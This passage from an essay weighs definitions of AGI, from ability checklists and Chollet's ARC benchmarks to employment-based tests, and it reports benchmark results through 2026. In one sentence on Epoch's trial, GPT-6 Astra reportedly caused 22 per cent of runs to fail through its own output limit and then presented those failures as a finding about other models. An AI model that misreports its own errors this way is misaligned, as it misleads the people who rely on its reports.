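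The tests also assume a particular education. The sample questions are in English, and some require knowing the name of the American president or the goals of the American civil rights movement. An excellent engineer in Seoul might lose points on these without being any less intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

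Human performance also changes with the tools people use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people a machine is compared with should have AI tools. They point out that to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, we should compare it with people driving modern cars, which already have some automatic safety features. If we apply this rule to office work, the standard will rise whenever people get better software. A machine could then stop counting as an AGI without getting any worse, unless the definition specifies the date of the human performance it uses as the standard.

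### Do human abilities fit machines?

The list of ten abilities comes from patterns in people's test scores, and machines may not have the same patterns. A psychologist can learn a lot from a short test because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who writes a clear, well-organised paragraph can almost certainly name the missing letter in "do_r". GPT-4 got full marks for writing but no points for a group of tasks that included this one. It receives text in chunks that are often whole words, which makes single letters hard to examine.

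If machines' abilities aren't correlated in the way ours are, a good score on a few reasoning tests is weaker evidence of general reasoning ability in a machine than in a person. Morris and colleagues warn that psychologists' tests may not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person. Burnell and colleagues think that some human faculties probably don't matter for machines and that machines will probably have others that we lack. Machines already have some, such as sensing distances with lasers.

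However, research that Hendrycks and colleagues cite found that many abilities of AI systems are strongly correlated with the amount of computing used to train them. A model with more training therefore tends to be better at many things, which looks a little like general intelligence in people. But the correlation may only reflect how much training each model had, and it doesn't show that machines' abilities fall into the same ten groups as ours.

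A definition by breadth can be useful even if its ten abilities don't correspond to separate parts of the machine. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, and for this purpose the abilities can serve as a checklist that keeps testers from forgetting something important, such as memory. This defends the list, but it doesn't justify judging a machine on a small sample of tasks under each heading, so testers have to check many tasks that they could safely skip with a person.

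The human list causes another problem when a machine gets the same result in a different way. Models can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a huge amount of earlier text, or for unreliable knowledge by searching the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. The warning is fair when the substitute works badly. Rereading everything, for example, takes a lot of computation and stops working once a task has gone on for weeks.

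But if a machine stored each day's work in files and reliably found what it needed a year later, a capability criterion should give it full credit for memory, since people also use diaries to remember things. Burnell and colleagues come closer to this view because they would test the whole system with its built-in tools. However, they note that looking up a historical date demonstrates search rather than memory. It seems best to let the purpose of the test decide whether search is allowed. An employer who needs the date can accept either method, but a tester who wants to know how the machine would manage without the internet must rule out online search.

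### What remains of the imitation criterion

None of these definitions requires a machine to pass as human, so it could begin every answer by stating that it is an AI and get the same score. It also never has to hide an ability. Adding ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal that it is a machine in a Turing test, but under these definitions it would earn points for speed.

Some items on the lists still reward human manners. Hendrycks and colleagues give three points for the quality of a system's voice, which should sound natural and "not robotic" and keep up a conversation without long delays. They also want its descriptions of pictures to be "human-like". A machine with a flat but clear voice would lose points for style, and how many would depend on the tester's impression. Burnell and colleagues also include expressing emotion through tone of voice. These items affect only a small part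 of the result, and testers could replace most of them without losing anything important, for instance by asking whether listeners understand the voice and whether the descriptions are accurate.

Burnell and colleagues also list deception as a social skill, along with cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. Deception is the skill a machine needs most in a Turing test, but in their framework it is a small part of one of ten faculties, and they note that it could be harmful.

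People have a larger influence through the choice of abilities. Harbour, the imaginary port system that communicates only in tables and diagrams, would lose points for writing and get few or none for hearing and speech. It might score lower on the ten abilities than a system that talks fluently but can't learn a new job. Harbour's greatest strength, learning new desk work quickly, would earn little more than a tenth of the total, because Hendrycks and colleagues would credit it mainly under memory storage and in the single point for adapting to feedback.

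## Can AGI be defined by how well a system learns and transfers skills?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills it didn't have before, which counts for little on a checklist of abilities. He argues that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because its developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or enough training data.

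### How developers buy skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can presumably learn many other things. Strong play is therefore decent evidence of general intelligence in a person, but not in Deep Blue, because programmers supplied its chess knowledge. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper that record a proof; the intelligence belonged to whoever worked out the proof.

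A system can also become highly skilled just by training on a lot of data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. But it played with a pool of just 16 characters, whereas the full game has over 100. Within days of the program being opened to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

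Chollet also considers a much simpler learner, which stores every situation it has seen together with the right action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and uses the action stored with it. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would get no better at handling situations unlike any it had stored.

### The definition

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, which specifies the tasks that count and the value of doing each one well. Calculating it also requires knowing the system's priors and experience, and the generalization difficulty of each task. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant information it receives while practising, excluding noise and anything it has already learned. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system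 can't get from its priors or from what worked in practice.

Leaving aside the value of the task, the score for one task is roughly:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of these scores over the whole scope. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough, so, like Legg and Hutter, he relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

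Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 60 per cent of its games, and count that level of skill as 1. Both start with a tenth of the solution built in, so their priors are 0.1. Half of the solution goes beyond what can be learned from their priors and practice games, so the generalization difficulty is 0.5. The quick learner needs ten practice games, from which it receives information worth 0.4, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The slow learner needs a hundred games because it keeps failing to absorb the information in them. Its experience adds up to 0.9, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. The quick learner is therefore twice as intelligent on this task, although both play equally well.

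A third program plays just as well without any practice, because its builders programmed the complete strategy into it. Nothing in the solution is new to the program, so the generalization difficulty is zero, which makes its score zero.

### The look-up table and the problem of priors

The third program's score shows how the definition deals with Block's look-up table. A machine gets no credit for answers it already contains, whatever method it uses to learn the rest.

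The rule gives oddly little credit for skills that a system learned honestly. A surgeon has already learned surgery, so a familiar kind of operation poses almost no generalization difficulty, and the surgeon would score close to zero on it. The definition therefore measures how well a system learns new tasks and leaves out much of what it can do now. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right, because a patient who needs an operation today needs a surgeon who already has the skill, though a hospital that faces a new disease every year also needs staff who learn well.

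A more serious difficulty is that we have to know a system's priors before we can discount them. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and Chollet concedes that it would be "generally impractical to fully quantify prior knowledge". He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. This works for two programs that start with the same short list of rules, but not for a person and a language model trained on a large part of the internet, since nobody can list everything relevant that the model learned. A model with a partial table of answers hidden in its training would appear to learn quickly.

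### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's practical answer was a test intended to hold priors and experience constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1) consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. For each puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of input and output grids and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. The solver then applies the rule to a new input, choosing the output grid's size and the colour of every cell, and the answer fails if any cell is wrong.

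In one puzzle, each input contains several small shapes and the output shows only one of them. A solver might first guess that the rule is to pick the largest shape, then reject that guess after finding an example that contradicts it. The correct rule is to pick the shape that appears most often. The solver then counts the shapes in the new input and draws the most common one on a grid of the right size.

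No two puzzles use the same rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The puzzles also avoid words, numerals and pictures of real things. Chollet wanted them to require only "core knowledge", the psychologists' term for assumptions that humans seem to have from birth. These assumptions concern objects (which hold together and don't vanish), agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as inside and outside.

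### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems much longer than most benchmarks. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

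ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. People need about 300 seconds for each puzzle, compared with 30 for the earlier ones. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved, but an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100 per cent. The best program in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle.

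ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, has a few possible actions, and must find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Thinking doesn't count as an action. For each game, the foundation paid ten members of the public to play it for the first time, and set each level's baseline at roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline is harder to match than the performance of a typical member of the public.

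When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best commercial model scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two newer models. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 per cent. The table gives some of the percentages in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
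|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Smaller systems have improved as well. The foundation's annual competition requires programs to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the results of 4 December, the best scoring 91.25 per cent, and that the winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent.

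GPT-6 Astra's result depended heavily on its harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. That run cost about $26,000. With a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000. The second run cost roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus small bonuses for success.

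Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues from this difference that the harness deserves the credit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6. The criticism is only partly fair, because the better harness manages the model's memory but contains no strategies for the games, and human players could also remember their reasoning between moves. But the score belongs to the model and harness together, just as a pass in the Turing test belongs to a model and its instructions.

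### What the scores say about the definition

A score of 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 measures skill. Chollet's definition divides skill by priors and experience, and the benchmark can't do this for a model whose training is unknown. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a reason to think that training contributed a lot. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model received grids of numbers without being told which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, it nevertheless called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses, so it had evidently seen plenty of ARC material before.

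Developers can also have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. If so, at least part of the skill came from large amounts of training data, as Chollet had warned it could.

Some much weaker systems may learn more efficiently. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that trained from scratch on the puzzles alone for an hour and a half. Its author, Vakde, argues that the benchmark is still far from saturated as a measure of learning from little data. Under Chollet's definition, a score of 44 per cent after training on about a thousand puzzles could indicate more intelligence than 98.5 per cent after training on a large part of the internet, but nobody can calculate how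 intelligent either system is by that definition.

Low cost isn't enough to show efficient learning either. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program that uses no neural network and scores 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. They supplied its pattern-matchers for core knowledge by hand, so some of its skill comes from their priors.

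ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the definition because it counts actions, a rough measure of how much experience the system needs within a game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. In *Beyond Turing*, published in Communications of the ACM less than two years after ChatGPT's release, Chollet said language models were "100% about memorization" and could not adapt. Today's models clearly can adapt, at least to small games they haven't seen.

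The action count still leaves out whatever a model learned before its first move. A developer could train it on thousands of games in the same style, which the foundation calls "domain-specific overfitting". To make this kind of training harder, the foundation keeps most games secret and makes them different from the public ones. These precautions limit how much a developer can prepare a model for the test, but they don't measure how much preparation a model has had.

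ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has it. That fits the definition, since 55 games with fixed rules and definite goals are a tiny part of what people can learn. ARC Prize now plans to test open-ended innovation and whether systems can improve themselves. However, if every passed test leads to a harder one, the series can only ever show that AGI has not been achieved. It needs a stopping rule, such as declaring success once designers repeatedly fail to find anything that people learn more efficiently than the machine.

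### Do current models transfer what they learn?

A system that learns each game quickly may still start from nothing every time. Transfer means that work on one task makes a different task easier, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for quick learning.

Some of it comes from researchers whom the foundation hired to build harnesses around three public games. The foundation then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't been able to see. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. This is slightly too strong, since neither game was among the original three and the harness helped greatly with one of the two. The result does show that transfer was unreliable, but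 the strategies tested were ones that people had built into the harness, not ones the model had learned for itself.

Newer systems clearly transfer knowledge between levels of the same game. In one test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code, and it kept and extended its earlier work as a maze game with guards became harder. It first built a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that does something similar with an openly available language model. The system tests guesses about the rules with short runs of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Without any training on the test games, it scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card.

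Transfer between games is harder to establish from these scores. The designers tried to make every game different from the rest. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. This stops a system from reusing an old solution, but it also leaves less for an intelligent system to carry over from one game to another.

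A direct test of transfer would compare a system that had practised on a related game with an identical one that hadn't. Chollet proposed something close to this in 2019. Developers would train a system on a known game, and an independent tester would then measure how much practice it needed on secret variants with new rules. If it needed 100 rounds to learn a variant from scratch but only 20 after playing the original, the earlier practice would have saved it 80 rounds. We know that the best models learn unfamiliar games very efficiently, but the ARC scores don't include this comparison, so we don't know how much one game helps them with the next.

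### Do people return through the priors?

Chollet's formula doesn't mention humans. A Martian could put Martian tasks into the scope, choose how much to value each one and rank every system on them. But Chollet thinks we should use human tasks and human priors, because human-relevant tasks are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary.

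Core knowledge makes the definition depend on humans again, but only to a fairly modest extent. Chollet notes that other animals, particularly other primates, share much of it. Unlike the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, it excludes anything that depends on schooling, such as the name of the American president, so an engineer in Seoul has no disadvantage. Chollet also acknowledges that psychologists haven't settled which assumptions people are born with, and that ARC may not capture them correctly.

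The assumptions still favour minds like ours. People find two-dimensional shapes easy, struggle with three dimensions and can hardly reason about four. They are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. A machine would get no credit in ARC for excelling at four-dimensional puzzles or finding the longest routes, because the designers rejected any task that people couldn't solve. Harbour might also do badly on ARC if it had no notion of a solid object, even if it could learn accountancy in a day.

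Humans therefore influence ARC through the choice of tasks and the assumed priors, and ARC-AGI-3 also compares systems with humans by counting actions. ARC still does not require a system to imitate humans. GPT-6 Astra lost no points for writing its notes in a compressed algebra that no ordinary player would use.

### Should adaptability replace AGI as the goal?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues want to drop both the comparison with humans and the word "general". Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, appeared in February 2026, and their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. They argue that humans aren't general at all. Evolution made us good at what mattered for survival, and we don't notice our limits because we rarely meet tasks we can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess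 player ever, who is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program.

They conclude that a definition of AGI based on human abilities contradicts itself. They reject Chollet's definition, among others, because he says that human cognition is general only "in a limited sense". They also reject definitions that cover every possible task, since no system with finite resources could do well at all of them. In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They expect the best results from specialized systems, such as one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry.

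Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to the claim that humans aren't general, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

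That answer is correct about people, but the charge of contradiction still fails. A general store doesn't stock every possible product. Similarly, "general" can mean that a system handles a wide range of tasks, and people handle a far wider range than a chess program does. Goertzel's reply to Gopnik, that some systems are more general than others, applies here too.

The new goal also keeps much of what it was supposed to replace. A system that can learn to beat people at any task they can do must be able to learn at least as broadly as a person, so human tasks still set the minimum. Chollet distinguishes a learner from the skills it produces. One general learner could train one specialist to fold proteins and another to fold laundry, so the advantages of specialised skills don't count against a general ability to learn.

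Speed is also an incomplete measure. A machine that already contained the answers, such as the look-up table, would appear to adapt instantly and score very well. Chollet's definition avoids this by accounting for prior knowledge, though this is hard in practice. Goldfeder and colleagues would need a similar correction, as well as a rule for deciding which tasks are new.

The paper's technical forecast has not held up well so far. The paper warned that models which generate text one token at a time become brittle over long interactions because their errors build up, and it favoured systems that learn an internal model of the world. Within nine months, general-purpose language models were completing long, unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people did. This weakens the case that a different kind of system is needed, but it doesn't refute the proposed goal, which is compatible with any design.

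The proposal also needs a criterion for which tasks outside the human range are useful, since a system could waste its effort on endless pointless ones. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility", but they mention economic value as one possible definition.

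## Can AGI be defined by the work a system can do?

Paid work provides a ready-made list of tasks that people want done. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test" based on this list, which he hoped would replace the Turing test. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, that to pass, AI programs must be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably.

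In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) considers a test good if it helps AI researchers make progress. Nilsson's test has an advantage by this standard because it gives partial credit, so a program that can do a tenth of all jobs gets a tenth of the marks. But researchers learn little about what to improve when a program narrowly fails the Turing test.

### From jobs to "economically valuable work"

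Nilsson illustrated the test with 22 occupations from a public list of more than 1,500, and used the same sample in a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide, so a program without a robot body couldn't pass. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and his answer was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

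No one person does all of these jobs, so if we counted only the jobs a system can already do, no human would be generally intelligent. MIRI, which leaned towards the employment test as its working definition of AGI, admitted that the test was a bit unfair for this reason. It suggested that many unusually skilled people could pass a vocational exam for nearly any job, given a lifetime to train for each one, and that an AGI could train itself much faster. On this reading, AGI is the ability to learn most jobs, which is close to Chollet's idea.

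OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is stricter than Nilsson's test in one respect, since doing a job acceptably isn't enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but accepts work "at or above human level". The charter's wording also matters commercially, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a clause about AGI.

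Some proposals use a single task instead of the whole economy. In the coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The test grew out of a 2007 prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that nobody would ever build such a robot. The Foresight Institute notes that Nilsson's list already includes this task under housekeeping. Goertzel's robot student has to enrol at a university, take classes as humans do and earn a degree. A degree covers much more than making coffee, but a system like the imaginary Almanac, which adapts stored answers, might do very well in the exams.

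In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. The result is easy to check, but an AI could pass by luck. If ten copies of a program each bet their $100,000 on a one-in-ten chance of $1 million, on average one would pass. Employment tests are harder to pass by luck or with one narrow skill, because they cover many kinds of work.

### One job, several verdicts

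Anyone testing whether a system can do "most economically valuable work" has to decide which jobs count, what share of them the system must do, how well, with how much supervision and at what cost. They also have to decide whether being able to do the work is enough or employers must actually use the system.

Suppose a paralegal, one of Nilsson's examples, earns $30 an hour and works 40 hours a week. She spends 16 hours drafting and summarising documents, 10 on legal research, 8 talking to clients and witnesses, and 6 delivering papers and setting up exhibits in court. Her firm tries an AI system that can do only the drafting and research, and nine in ten of its documents are good enough to use.

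If we count only computer work, the system can do every kind of task in the job. If we count all her work, it can do 26 hours out of 40, or 65 per cent, which is still "most". But if we count whole jobs, it scores zero, because the firm still needs someone to meet the clients and go to court.

Whether the system's work is good enough to meet a definition depends on how it compares with the paralegal's. If nine in ten of her documents are also good enough, the system equals her, which meets RAND's definition for this part of the job but not OpenAI's, which requires the system to outperform her. The system's mistakes may also be worse than hers, because a clumsy sentence does the firm little harm but an invented court case could lose it a client.

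Somebody therefore has to find the bad documents. Suppose the system costs $100 a week and a lawyer does the extra checking at $150 an hour. The paralegal's 26 hours cost $780. If checking takes the lawyer four hours, the total is $700 and the firm saves $80. If it takes five hours, the total is $850 and the firm loses $70, even though the system is equally capable in both cases.

Businesses can use AI heavily while people still supervise it. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Yet in interactive sessions, the agents spent 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person to answer. Employees found plenty for the agents to do, but the hours don't show that the agents could have done it autonomously.

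Finally, the firm's insurer might refuse to cover documents written by AI. The firm would then stop using the system, even though it could do the work as well as before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. The wording of a question can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years, much less than the 69-year gap between these two.

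Nilsson chose to measure ability rather than actual adoption, and wrote that we can test whether we are able to automate a job without waiting for anyone to do so. This seems right for a definition of AGI, because otherwise a change in insurance rules could make a machine an AGI without any change in the machine itself. Anyone planning for unemployment would have more reason to measure adoption.

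### What the measurements found

OpenAI researchers built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test models on real work before employers adopt them widely. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations with high total wages, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, such as producing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

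For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. That model is now more than a year old, and the scores of successive OpenAI models had been rising at a roughly steady rate.

GDPval leaves out some of the hardest parts of a job. The instructions contain all the context a model needs, so it doesn't have to ask a colleague what the client wants. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The result also depends on the judges, as two experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

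*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 whole projects of computer work, most of them from freelancers who had already done them for clients. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. One project is to redesign an engagement ring around a different cut of stone and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company to match a recorded voiceover.

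The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

Scores have risen quickly since then. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent within a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

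Better tools may explain part of the early rise. For the test of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a full computer desktop with more than 30 professional applications and allowed up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the project's $150 budget ran out, compared with the $200 that the median project had cost when done by a human.

These projects also show why evaluators have to inspect the work closely. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety tried out an automated judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress,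 but it greatly exaggerated how much work the models could do.

In the original study, the human evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of the test's reliability than it seems, because about 98 per cent of projects failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2 per cent of projects at random would agree about 96 per cent of the time. Evaluators' agreement will be a better guide to reliability now that a model passes about two projects in five.

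In an October trial, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

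Graders checked the results against the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

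*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, so whether they could do that work depends on whether Epoch judges them by its standard for contractors or for staff.

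### Why these results can all be true

The same model could average 82 per cent at Epoch and complete no task, because completing a task means meeting every requirement on its list. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each. It would meet all ten only about 14 per cent of the time. Given 11 such tasks, it would fail all of them about one time in five. This is only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't independent.

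GDPval instead measures whether one piece of work is at least as good as another. Two equally skilled professionals would each beat the other about half the time, so a score near 50 per cent suggests a model is close to the professionals' level on these tasks. A good Epoch employee, by contrast, should normally score near 100 per cent. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer would presumably fall short of the first on some projects, so we shouldn't assume humans would score 100 per cent either.

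Results also depend on the kind of work. In autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to equalling professionals on GDPval, but no agent could complete more than 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects, many of which involve 3D design, video or audio. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so length does not seem to explain the low completion rate. Current models can finish some long coding projects in minutes but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

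Testers also decide which tasks to keep. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the task had stayed in, the models might not have failed everything. The November result is fair for the tasks that remained, but it understates how much of Epoch's work a model could do.

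Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) limited *GDPx* to a few fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. The best model scored only 12 per cent when they released the benchmark in early November. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. Choosing fields by expected earnings makes sense for predicting where the newest models will be worth their price, but it is a poor way to measure generality because it leaves out whole industries, including government and real estate.

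Even on the same projects, the share of work a system can do depends on whether we count the projects or their value. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, and the total was about $144,000. An agent that completed every project costing up to $200 and none of the others would complete about half the projects but earn at most about $24,000, or 17 per cent of the total.

None of these tests can show whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, because they all leave out most physical work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI that matches most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition, and notes that the definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. His verdict is compatible with Epoch's, because a model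 can match many experts at many computer tasks and still fall short of one organisation's standard for finished work.

### Is economic value a measure of intelligence?

If we measure a machine by the economic value of the work it can do, the result depends on what people will pay for that work as well as on the machine's abilities. Suppose a small economy spends $40 billion a year on accounting and $60 billion on nursing, and a machine can do all the accounting and none of the nursing. It can do 40 per cent of the work by value. If accountants' pay then doubles, the figure rises to 57 per cent, so the machine can now do most of the work by value even though it hasn't changed.

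Pay reflects scarcity, bargaining power and licensing rules as well as difficulty. A parent earns nothing for looking after a child at home, while a nanny earns a wage for the same work. Washing dishes pays little, but a robot that could clear the tables and clean the glasses in any restaurant would need abilities that many expensive financial programs lack.

A defender of these definitions can reply that every measure of general ability needs a list of tasks and a way to weight them. Wages are at least public and reflect what many people want done, whereas a reference machine or ten equal weights may reflect the choices of a few researchers. Testers could also use wages from a single year, so that later pay rises wouldn't change the result. This is a good defence of using economic value to choose tasks, but it doesn't make money a measure of intelligence. A result weighted by wages is better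 evidence of a machine's likely effect on the economy than of its generality.

### Jobs that disappear

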